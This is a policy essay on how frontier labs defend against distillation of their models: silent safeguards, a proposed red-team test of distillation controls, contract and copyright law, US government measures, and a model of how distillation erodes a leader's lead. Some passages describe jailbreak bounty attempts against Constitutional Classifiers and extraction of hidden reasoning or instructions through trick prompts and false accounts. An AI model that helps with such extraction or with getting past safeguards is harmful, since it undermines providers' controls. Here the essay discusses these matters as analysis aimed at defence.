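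The main objection to secret weakening is that classifiers make mistakes, and customers can't report mistakes they don't know about. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, when Fable 5 was new, its safety filters switched the user to a weaker model in response to the question "What is protein?" The switch was visible, so the writer could complain, and the same question later got a normal answer. If Fable had instead given a poor explanation of protein, the writer might have concluded that the model was bad at biology.

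Silent safeguards could harm researchers more than other users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that no clear line separates the development of frontier models from other AI research, including a lot of safety work. A safety researcher whose experiment fails needs to know whether the idea was wrong or a safeguard had weakened Claude's answers. Published test scores would also become unreliable, because running thousands of benchmark questions looks rather like distillation.

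Secretly degrading answers also works least well against the distillers it targets. The agencies themselves report that Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A firm that checks its training data might discover within days that the answers had got worse. An ordinary customer, who has no such system, would keep trusting them. Refusing openly gives the distiller some information, but it is the better choice because a wrongly suspected customer can object or go elsewhere.

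### A test outsiders could run

Anthropic let outside security researchers attack a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. By early 2025, more than 180 of them had spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, and none had succeeded, according to BGR's *Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI*. An early version had refused too many harmless questions. A later one blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts in Anthropic's own test and refused only 0.38% more harmless prompts than an unprotected Claude, but it needed 23.7% more computing power.

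To test the distillation controls, a team from a body such as UK AISI could act as the distiller, with Anthropic's permission, a fixed budget and several weeks. The employees who ban accounts would not know which ones belonged to the team. The team would then train three copies of one base model: one without any of Claude's answers, one on answers collected with the controls off, and one on the answers it managed to collect with the controls on. All three would get the same reinforcement learning before the final tests, because Javaheri and colleagues showed that a defence can look effective until the model has had that training.

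If the three students' scores are S_none, S_off and S_on, the share of the benefit that the controls removed is

(S_off − S_on) / (S_off − S_none)

Suppose the student scores 50 without Claude and 70 with unrestricted access. A score of 52 with the controls on would mean the controls removed 90% of the benefit, while a score of 66 would mean they removed only 20%, even if the amount of reasoning extracted fell by 99%. The team would also know exactly how much reasoning it had extracted, and could compare this with Anthropic's count to measure how much extraction the company misses.

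Meanwhile, a group of consenting customers would record every wrongful block and the harm it caused them. The group should include developers of long-running agents and people who study models' reasoning, because they are the most likely to trigger the filters. The team could publish all these figures without revealing its methods, and would need to repeat the test every few months because both the models and the distillers' techniques change.

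## Whether contracts and law can bind a distiller

A provider whose technical controls fail can still take legal action. Its contract is most useful against a customer who signed up under a real name and has assets that an American court can reach, and much less useful against a foreign developer that bought the model's answers from someone else. No court can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. The American government can punish a company that never signed a contract with the provider, and it threatened to do so in July 2026. But the binding rule it introduced that November restricts Chinese developers' computing power, whether or not they distil.

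### What the terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to build competing models. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) applies to individuals, and a separate agreement applies to businesses and the API. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* applies to businesses and the API, and its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) applies to individuals. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* applies to developers.

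| Terms | What the customer may not do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | None in the clause |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025 version) | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI’s products and services" | Private models that sort or classify data; fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service |
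| Anthropic, businesses | Use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Anthropic's express approval; fine-tuning through Anthropic's own service |
| Anthropic, individuals | Develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" | None in the clause |
| Google, Gemini API (2025 version) | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" | None in the clause |

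OpenAI and Google have since updated their business terms. OpenAI's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. Google's March 2026 version still bans developing competing models, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Gemini API Terms of Service*. In November 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times described OpenAI's ban and its exceptions as still in place.

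OpenAI's exception for classifiers would let a bank use GPT to label customer complaints and train a small model on the labels, provided the bank did not share that model. Anthropic's business terms have no such exception, though a model that sorts complaints hardly competes with Claude. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* permit fine-tuning through Anthropic's own service, which keeps the resulting model under Anthropic's control. None of the clauses defines competition. Alibaba's Qwen plainly competes with GPT, but a university's free mathematics model probably doesn't.

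OpenAI's terms restrict what customers do with outputs, whereas Anthropic's and Google's restrict what customers use the service for. If a company used a model for customer support and decided a year later to train a rival chatbot on the saved answers, OpenAI's clause would clearly apply. Anthropic would have to argue that the company accessed Claude to build a competitor, even though it was using Claude to answer customers at the time.

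But OpenAI's business agreement has a gap too, because it defines output as the response to a customer's own input and excludes responses generated for other users. A customer who buys someone else's transcripts and trains on them might therefore not breach this clause.

### Buying the answers second-hand

Suppose a reseller in Singapore opens accounts with Anthropic under false names and sells a million of Claude's answers to a smaller developer in China. The developer trains its model on them in Malaysia and publishes the weights.

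| Step | Who has agreed to Anthropic's terms | Where Anthropic could bring a claim | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reseller opens accounts | The reseller | Arbitration in San Francisco, or a California court for an injunction | Limited damages and an order to stop |
| The follower buys the answers | Only the reseller | An American court, if it has jurisdiction over the follower, or a Chinese one | Damages for inducing the reseller's breach |
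| The follower trains its model | Nobody new | The same courts, or possibly a Malaysian one | An order to stop, if it comes in time |
| The follower publishes the weights | None of the people who download them, as far as this model is concerned | Wherever the follower has assets | Removal of the follower's own copy |

Anthropic's claim against the reseller is straightforward. The terms forbid resale and helping anyone else to train a competitor, and a reseller that signs up under a false name is still bound by them. Singapore, China and the United States have joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. Anthropic could therefore use an award to collect if it could find the reseller and its money.

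Arbitration can start too late to help, though. Anthropic's terms require 45 days of informal talks first, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. Anthropic can skip the talks and ask a court for an injunction, but by then it will usually have closed the accounts anyway.

Suing one reseller would also do little to the market, because there are a great many of them. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes a House committee's April 2026 report on the trade. The committee examined two public repositories of software for rerouting requests to American models. Other programmers had copied and modified these repositories about 11,000 times. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions, at a fraction of Anthropic's official price.

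The follower is the better target, but it never agreed to Anthropic's terms. California law lets a company sue an outsider who knowingly induces someone to break a contract, but in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) the state's supreme court required a separate wrongful act if the parties could end the contract at will. Anthropic's terms let either side end the contract with notice, so Anthropic might have to show that the follower took part in the false registrations. An American court would also need jurisdiction over the follower, and Chinese courts have rarely enforced American judgments. The arbitration treaty doesn't help, because the follower never agreed to arbitrate.

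OpenAI would have a stronger contract claim against DeepSeek if its memo to Congress is right that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees were involved in the distillation. An employee who opens an account for work may bind the employer to the account's terms. This gives a careful distiller another reason to buy access from a reseller.

Once the weights are public, a court order against the follower can remove only the copies the follower controls. People who downloaded the model accepted the follower's licence, if any, and an injunction against the follower doesn't normally bind them. Anthropic could ask a hosting site to take the model down, but the legal procedure for forcing prompt removal depends on copyright, which Anthropic probably doesn't have in someone else's weights.

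### Paying for the answers twice

The damages available under Anthropic's contract are small. Its business terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with no exception for training a competing model.

At full price and 3,000 tokens per exchange, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have cost about $11.3 million. If Anthropic won the maximum award, the distiller would pay that sum a second time. If one campaign in ten ended in such an award, the expected cost of distilling would rise by 10%, which resellers' discounts could easily offset.

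Anthropic might be able to recover damages above the limit in its own contract. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's supreme court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, though it can for an ordinary breach. Anthropic would therefore have to prove fraud or some other wrong besides the breach, and the false account details would be its best evidence.

OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement gives it more protection by allowing claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions and removing the overall limit on liability for wilful misconduct. OpenAI would still have to prove how much business it lost because a rival trained on GPT. That would require estimating how much distillation improved the rival's model, and no accuser has published such an estimate.

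### Who owns a machine's answer

Copyright binds people who have signed no contract, so it would solve the problem with resellers, but American copyright requires a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture that the applicant said a machine had made by itself. When Claude solves a physics problem, nobody at Anthropic has written the solution, so Anthropic probably can't claim copyright in it.

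Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that copyright largely does not cover model outputs and weights. If so, it is unclear whether the labs have anything to license. Henderson is a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Lemley teaches law at Stanford.

Even if copyright covered outputs, OpenAI's terms assign its rights in them to the customer. Anthropic assigns its rights only "Subject to Customer’s compliance with these Terms", so it could argue that a distiller never received those rights. This might matter in countries that recognise copyright in AI-generated work. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture, but gave it to the person who had written the prompts, not to the model's developer. On that reasoning, a distiller who prompted Claude would own the copyright in its answers.

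A lab that sued for copyright infringement would also face accusations of hypocrisy, since it defends its own training on books as fair use. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025), a post on an Indian intellectual-property blog, opens with Henderson and Lemley's version of that charge. Courts could still treat distillation and training on books differently. In 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of legal rulings to build a competing research service, and Ross appealed. A follower that trains a competing chatbot on Claude's outputs looks more like Ross than like a lab training on novels.

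### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

The lack of copyright may also weaken the contract. Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts," state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, and contract claims arise under state law. Preemption stops companies from using contracts to recreate a monopoly Congress chose not to grant. *Contractual Override* (2025), an article on contracts that restrict what copyright permits, notes that a copyright owner's exclusive rights are subject to the Act's exceptions. One of these is fair use, which a contract can take away from the customer.

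Courts disagree about how far copyright law preempts contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced terms against a man who bought telephone listings on disc and resold them online. The listings had no copyright, but the court reasoned that the terms were not preempted because a contract binds only the people who accept it, whereas copyright binds everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic could rely on this case, at least against their own customers.

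The lyrics website Genius lost a similar claim. It suspected that Google was copying its lyrics, so it hid a Morse code message in the apostrophes, and the message turned up in Google's results. Genius sued over its terms of service, which banned commercial copying. In 2022 the appeals court in New York held that copyright law preempted the claim. A lab could likewise use a watermark to prove that a follower trained on its answers and still lose the case.

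*X v. Bright Data* (2024) is more directly relevant to the labs because a federal court in San Francisco decided it. Bright Data collected and sold public posts from X, which X's terms forbade. Judge William Alsup dismissed X's claims, finding that they conflicted with copyright law. X's users own their posts, much as OpenAI's customers own the outputs they generate.

The labs' best reply is that their terms restrict training, not copying. An OpenAI customer may publish or sell an answer but may not use it to train a rival, and copyright gives nobody an exclusive right to learn from a text. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that lasting advantage in AI comes more from accumulated learning than from any single output, and describes how AI companies use contracts to allocate that learning. A court that treated learning as separate from the text might enforce the ban on training rivals.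 Henderson and Lemley are more pessimistic about the labs' chances, and expect bans on competition to fare worse than bans on harmful use.

### Secrets and false accounts

A company suing under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act must show that it took reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret and that someone acquired it by "improper means". The Act's definition of that term includes misrepresentation but expressly excludes reverse engineering. Studying a product you bought honestly to learn how it works is therefore lawful under this Act, even if a contract forbids it.

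Claude's ordinary answers make poor trade secrets because Anthropic sells them to anyone who qualifies, and its business terms classify outputs as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic might have a stronger claim against a distiller who collects answers in bulk. Compulife, which sells life-insurance quotes, sued competitors after a hacker took more than 40 million quotes from its public website. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take so many could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, while many of Claude's answers did not exist until the distiller asked for them.

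Protected reasoning is much closer to a conventional trade secret, because the labs hide it and rivals want it. If a follower used false accounts and a trick to extract it, a lab could plausibly call that misrepresentation. The Act also applies to conduct abroad if someone does something in the United States to further the theft, which might include sending requests to an American server. A separate law against breaking digital locks is less promising, because it only covers locks on copyrighted works, and machine-written reasoning may not qualify for copyright.

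The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act when he searched a database he was allowed to use, even though he did so for a purpose his department forbade. By the same logic, a customer who trains a model on answers from a valid account does not violate the Act.

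A provider has a stronger case once it has told a company to stay out. In 2008 Facebook ordered Power Ventures, a social-media startup, to stop collecting its users' data and blocked its internet addresses. Power switched addresses and carried on, and in 2016 an appeals court in San Francisco held it liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Anthropic could strengthen its position by sending each suspected distiller a formal notice that revokes any permission to use Claude. If the company came back through a reseller, Anthropic would have a claim under the act as well as one for breach of contract. Civil damages under the act cover losses such as the cost of investigating, so they would probably be small compared with the value of a better model.

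### Competition law as a defence

A distiller could also argue that the contractual ban on distillation is illegal. California voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful business, but the court in *Ixchel* held that restraints between businesses should be judged by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A court would therefore weigh the labs' need to recoup their development costs against the harm to rivals that can't afford to build frontier models themselves.

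American antitrust law usually lets a company choose its customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete hard with one another, so a distiller would struggle to show that any of them has a monopoly. The similarity of their terms does not prove that they agreed on them. The labs must take more care when they exchange information about suspected distillers, because an agreement to refuse the same customer is riskier than three separate decisions to do so.

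This defence, like the wider complaint about the ban, would work much better for a small American developer than for a company that used thousands of false accounts.

A term that no court would uphold can still deter a startup, which may comply rather than pay a lawyer to find out whether the term is enforceable. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Henderson and Lemley want legislators rather than companies to decide which uses of AI to forbid, but they acknowledge that developers have fewer tools against harmful misuse if their terms are unenforceable. A statute on distillation could forbid obtaining outputs through false accounts without restricting a researcher who names the teacher model in a paper.

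### Lawsuits so far

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley found that no model creator had sought damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, and that the labs had only suspended some accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since described responding to distillers with bans, technical fixes and reports to other labs and the government, but not with lawsuits. Arbitration is private, so a claim could have gone unnoticed.

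A lawsuit against a distiller might resemble the one that OpenEvidence, an American company with a chatbot for doctors, filed against its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. OpenEvidence alleged that someone at Pathway used another person's medical credentials and trick prompts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. But OpenEvidence was trying to protect instructions written by its own staff, which are easier to claim as property than a model's answers.

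The labs have good reasons to hesitate to sue. A defendant could demand records of how OpenAI or Anthropic obtained its own training data, which authors are also suing over. If a court ruled that preemption voids the ban on distillation, every American customer would be free to ignore it. Even a win might produce nothing from a company in Beijing. The existing uncertainty suits the labs fairly well, because cautious customers obey the terms.

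ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, prohibited distilling rival models in 2023, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, and Anthropic has not accused it of distillation. ByteDance had a large American business to protect, so it may have obeyed because it was exposed to American law. But this is only one company, and it may have had other reasons.

### What the American government can do

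| Measure | What it can reach that a contract can't | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4 | Intelligence that no single company has | Issued 23 April; creates no offence or penalty |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Foreign companies, through a public list and sanctions | A House committee advanced it on 22 April; it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |
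| Sanctions and Entity List designations | A company's suppliers, banks and American assets | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised them on 23 July; officials were still citing his statement in mid-November |
| Commerce Department computing rule | Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November; some existing operators need permission by 17 February 2027 |

In his April memo to federal agencies, Kratsios promised that the administration would share information about foreign campaigns with American labs, help them coordinate and develop defences, and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The security agencies' September advisory fits the plan to share information. But a memo to agencies can't make distillation a crime. IAPS, a Washington think tank that had called for intervention, said in a follow-up paper, *AI Distillation Attacks*, that the government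 still needed specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

The bill in Congress would provide some of the missing accountability. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require the government to assess model-extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Both chambers must pass the bill and the president must sign it before it becomes law. The list might be useful even without sanctions, because banks, cloud companies and customers could consult it. But because the September advisory contained errors, the companies listed ought to be able to see and answer the evidence.

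Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted this and similar statements as dividing distillation into a category the administration accepts and one it may punish. Officials have not published a number of exchanges or a degree of deception that would put a company in the second category. When Reuters asked about distillation on 17 November, the Commerce Department referred to earlier statements, including Bessent's, and Reuters' report mentions no designation.

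The Entity List restricts exports of American goods and technology to the companies on it. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, for reasons other than distillation, and in 2026 Anthropic accused both of distilling Claude. If Anthropic is right, being on the list didn't stop either company. A listing makes it harder to buy chips, but a listed company can still query an API through a reseller.

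Financial sanctions from the Treasury would do more damage, and the Treasury can impose them without first winning a lawsuit. Sanctions can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it, and foreign banks often cut off sanctioned companies to protect their own access to dollars. Alibaba has far more to lose than a private company that works mostly in China, because its shares trade in New York and it has a cloud business in many countries. But sanctioning Alibaba would also hurt American investors and risk retaliation, so the threat is harder to carry out.

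Officials also considered measures against the finished models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* lists several proposals, including an emergency declaration restricting transactions in Chinese models and a ban on their use in government systems. Such restrictions could reduce a distiller's revenue where a private lab has no contract to enforce. But the main emergency-powers law exempts "information or informational materials", and it is unsettled whether freely downloadable weights qualify. A general ban would also apply to models whose developers distilled nothing.

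Criminal prosecution is a narrower option. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommends enforcing rules against credential fraud and prosecuting trade-secret theft where it applies, instead of banning a broad class of models. The Supreme Court helped prosecutors somewhat in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which held that lying to win a contract can be fraud even if the liar intended no financial loss. A reseller that paid Anthropic's full price under a false name might therefore be guilty of fraud. But China doesn't extradite its citizens, so prosecution is most useful against resellers and middlemen in the United States or friendly countries.

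### The November rule on computing power

The Commerce Department's rule applies to certain overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. According to VOA, the department issued guidance on 1 December that gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the department will consider requests case by case. The rule doesn't prohibit buying, selling or training on a model's outputs.

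It could still hinder distillers, because they need chips to train models on the answers they collect. But it affects the accused companies unequally. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

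The rule might also make distillation more attractive, because answers bought from a frontier model are most useful to developers short of chips. A Chinese company that had never used Claude would lose the same data centres as one that had copied it for months, so the rule gives neither a reason to avoid copying Claude.

### How to tell whether enforcement works

A court judgment would be the clearest test of private enforcement. OpenAI or Anthropic could start by suing a reseller that has signed a contract with it and is based in the United States, Singapore or Britain, where the lab would have a realistic chance of collecting money. The court would have to decide whether preemption blocks the claim, and the lab could use the case to obtain payment records that identify the reseller's customers. The judgment would deter others only if the reseller had to pay much more than it had earned.

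Resale prices on Taobao would provide further evidence. If lawsuits and prosecutions made resale riskier, sellers should raise their prices or disappear. Account bans could have the same effect, so the most informative evidence would be a price rise that followed a well-publicised case when Anthropic had not changed its controls.

Sanctions would be easier to evaluate if the government imposed them on some accused companies before others. Suppose two companies each send 10 million disguised exchanges a month to American models, and the Treasury sanctions one. A year later, the sanctioned company sends 2 million a month and the unsanctioned company sends 8 million. Better technical controls could explain the unsanctioned company's 20% drop. If those controls affected both companies equally, sanctions would account for the sanctioned company's further drop from 8 million to 2 million, a 75%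 reduction.

The labs would have to combine their records to make this comparison, because a company might switch from Claude to GPT. They would also need to check whether the sanctioned company was buying transcripts from the other company.

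## Whether restraint by leading labs leaks to followers

Technical controls and contracts have made distillation harder without stopping it. If a leading lab holds back a capability because it might be dangerous, and followers obtain it anyway, the lab has given up time or revenue without making anyone safer. How much distillation contributes to the leak depends on what the lab held back, because a distiller can learn only from a model's outputs.

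### Four kinds of restraint

| What the leading lab does | What a distiller can copy | How followers might get the capability anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't train a stronger model | Only the models already on sale | Their own research, or another lab's stronger model |
| Trains it but keeps it internal | Nothing directly | Research ideas, departing staff, or a later product that learned from the internal model |
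| Sells access but withholds the weights and reasoning | Answers, grades and tasks, plus any reasoning it manages to extract | Distillation |
| Sells access with safeguards | The answers that the safeguards let through | Distillation, followed by release without equivalent safeguards |

A lab that decides not to train a stronger model gives distillers nothing new to copy, though they can still catch up with its existing models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that distilling other labs' models and imitating their ideas mainly help a developer catch up. To overtake the leaders, he argues, it would have to do better research than they do, although catching up first would make that easier.

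Distillers can't send requests to a model that its developer keeps internal, but knowledge about it can still spread when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. Learning that something is possible also helps followers, which Ho calls a "four minute mile" effect. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A lab that doesn't disclose an internal model therefore helps followers less than one that publishes the model's test scores.

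Followers may also pick up some of an internal model's ability through the lab's own products. Labs routinely distil large models into cheaper ones for sale, and a follower can then copy the cheaper model.

The leak comes mainly from the models that labs sell. Followers can switch quickly to each new model, as MiniMax reportedly did with Claude. Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm, concludes that every Western advance creates "another teacher for Chinese labs".

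If a lab sells its model with safeguards, a distilled copy may lack them, but the safeguards can also keep the copy from gaining some capabilities.

### The lead as time to prepare

The argument that distillation erodes restraint is that helping followers catch up faster leaves defenders less time to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before a similar capability becomes available without the same safeguards.

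Browser security is an example. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the institute's researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public before users received them, so an attacker could study a fix to find a flaw that users still had. A few months' warning would give a browser maker time to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

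A lab can also use a lead to do its own safety work. With a six-month lead, it could test a new model for three months and still release it first, but not if the lead shrank to three months. Anthropic made a similar argument about countries in February 2026, when it wrote that distillation lets foreign labs close a lead that export controls are meant to preserve.

But leading labs also compete with each other. If Anthropic paused alone, it would probably lose its lead to OpenAI before Moonshot caught up. Distillation by followers matters more if the leading labs slow down together. Lambert, in Interconnects, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 the third-strongest model in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of everything from xAI, Google and Meta. If he was right, Moonshot would have been the developer closest to overtaking Anthropic and OpenAI had they agreed to pause.

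Lambert doubts the leak has been very dangerous so far. He thinks even an open release of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability, would have done relatively little harm by July 2026. But he expects far stronger models, and considers it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" for closed models to stay several months ahead of open ones. He also warns that three, six or even nine months is very little time to prepare.

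### Followers that depend on their teachers

Followers' dependence on copying could also strengthen the case for restraint. If a follower makes much of its progress by copying the leading labs, it will probably slow down when they do. The labs would then lose less of their lead in a joint pause than they fear.

Followers probably depend on leading labs to some extent, because they have so much less computing power. According to Ho, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. He guesses that distillation lets a developer get by with several times less computing power, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 also arrived late, and one anonymous source blamed the delay partly on safeguards, which is weak evidence of dependence.

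However, followers also do a lot of their own research. Ho points out that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on computing for experiments than for final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if copying were enough. Moonshot claims that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Lambert concludes from K3's quality that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He still expects American companies to make the best models, but he thinks people should take the possibility of a Chinese lead more seriously after K3.

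Blocking distillation might slow followers at first but make them more independent later. A follower that loses access to Claude has more reason to develop its own methods or to buy training data from Chinese suppliers. Lambert has heard that this industry is growing, though its budgets are far below the billions that Anthropic spends.

The dependence argument also requires nearly all the leading labs to pause. If Anthropic stops and OpenAI continues, followers can copy GPT instead.

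### A simple model of a pause

A small calculation shows how distillation can both erode a lead and make followers dependent. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let G be the leader's lead over a follower, in points on an index of ability. The leader gains r points a year, and the follower gains g points a year from its own work. Distillation gives the follower another kG points a year, because it has more to learn from a teacher that is further ahead. The gap therefore changes at the rate

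dG/dt = r − g − kG

It stops changing when the follower's two sources of progress together match the leader's:

G* = (r − g) / k

Now suppose the leader stops improving while the follower continues as before. From that moment the gap shrinks as

G(t) = (G* + g/k) · e^(−kt) − g/k

and the follower draws level after

t = ln(r/g) / k

years, where r is the leader's speed before the pause.

This estimate assumes that r, the leader's speed, is 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. SCSP puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 163, so the best score rose by 13 points in ten months. SCSP puts Kimi K3 at 158, which is 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, or about four months at the leader's speed.

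A 5-point gap doesn't reveal how much the follower relies on copying. The three followers in this table all stay 5 points behind until the pause:

| Follower's own progress (g) | Pull of distillation (k) | Time to draw level after the leader stops | Time to draw level if distillation stops too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 1 | 4.9 months | 6 months |
| 5 points a year | 2 | 6.6 months | 12 months |
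| 0 | 3 | Never, but the gap halves every 2.8 months | Never, and the gap stays at 5 points |

Followers that copy more take longer to catch up with a leader that has stopped, as the dependence argument predicts. A follower that makes no progress of its own keeps getting closer to its teacher but never passes it.

The erosion argument also holds. Blocking distillation at the start of the pause gives the leader about one extra month against the most independent follower and more than five extra months against the follower with g = 5. So followers that depend more on copying are less dangerous during a pause, and a lab gains more by blocking distillation against them.

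Blocking distillation earlier would help much more. If the labs had shut distillers out a year before pausing, the follower with g = 10 would have fallen 10 points behind and needed one year to catch up, while the follower with g = 5 would have fallen 15 points behind and needed three years. This assumes that neither follower finds a substitute for the lost answers, which is optimistic.

A lab may also slow down without stopping. If the leader halves its speed to 7.5 points a year, the follower with g = 10 catches up in about 13 months. The follower with g = 5 never catches up, because it still needs an improving teacher to keep pace, but its gap shrinks to 1.25 points.

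The same equation can describe a lab that keeps improving but holds each model back for three months before selling it. The follower then learns from a model 3.75 points below the lab's best. It stays 5 points behind that model, so its gap to the lab's best settles at 8.75 points, or seven months. According to the equation, each month of delay adds a month to the lab's lead over the follower, but the lab loses a month's sales.

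### What the model leaves out

The term kG includes more than distillation. A follower that is further behind also has more to learn from published papers, new employees and products it can imitate. Attributing the whole term to distillation exaggerates what blocking distillation would achieve.

The speeds are not fixed either. Chip restrictions could reduce g, and a follower that gets close could make the leader rush. Cheap open models could slow the leader instead. Lambert quotes Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, as calling them "inherently decelerationist". Lambert argues that they cut the leading labs' profits, which leaves less to invest in the next model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. If such models do cut profits, r could fall without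 any lab choosing restraint.

The gap has also never been as steady as the calculation assumes. By SCSP's approximate figures, American models led Chinese ones by 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. If the gap were 8 points at the start of the pause instead of 5, all the finite times in the table would be 60% longer. A follower can also catch up at programming while remaining far behind at something else, and a single index may not show this.

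### How far behind the followers are

Most of the measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing followers with leading labs.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
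| Lambert | General ability after Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months, his estimate |
| UK AISI | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

To get the four-month figure, Epoch took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher raised the average lag to six months.

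Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the models might count as level under a generous test but would not under a strict one. The average gap in Epoch's study was 8 points, or a little over six months at 15 points a year, which fits the strict figure better.

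Even six months may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers can aim for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also can't score models that the leading labs keep to themselves, so its estimate doesn't measure how far followers are behind the labs' best internal models.

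The lag in general ability grew slightly between Epoch's two studies, while the lag in hacking measured by UK AISI shrank. UK AISI based its 2026 figure on two models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Epoch used a different set of tests for its later GLM-5.3 figure, so that figure doesn't necessarily mean that the lag grew again.

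None of these figures measures copying. The model predicts a steady four-month lag for a follower that advances by distilling a leader's models, but a company that did the same research four months later, with no access to Claude or GPT, would show the same lag.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. Few distillers could have had access to the model, so the limited release was close to keeping it internal.

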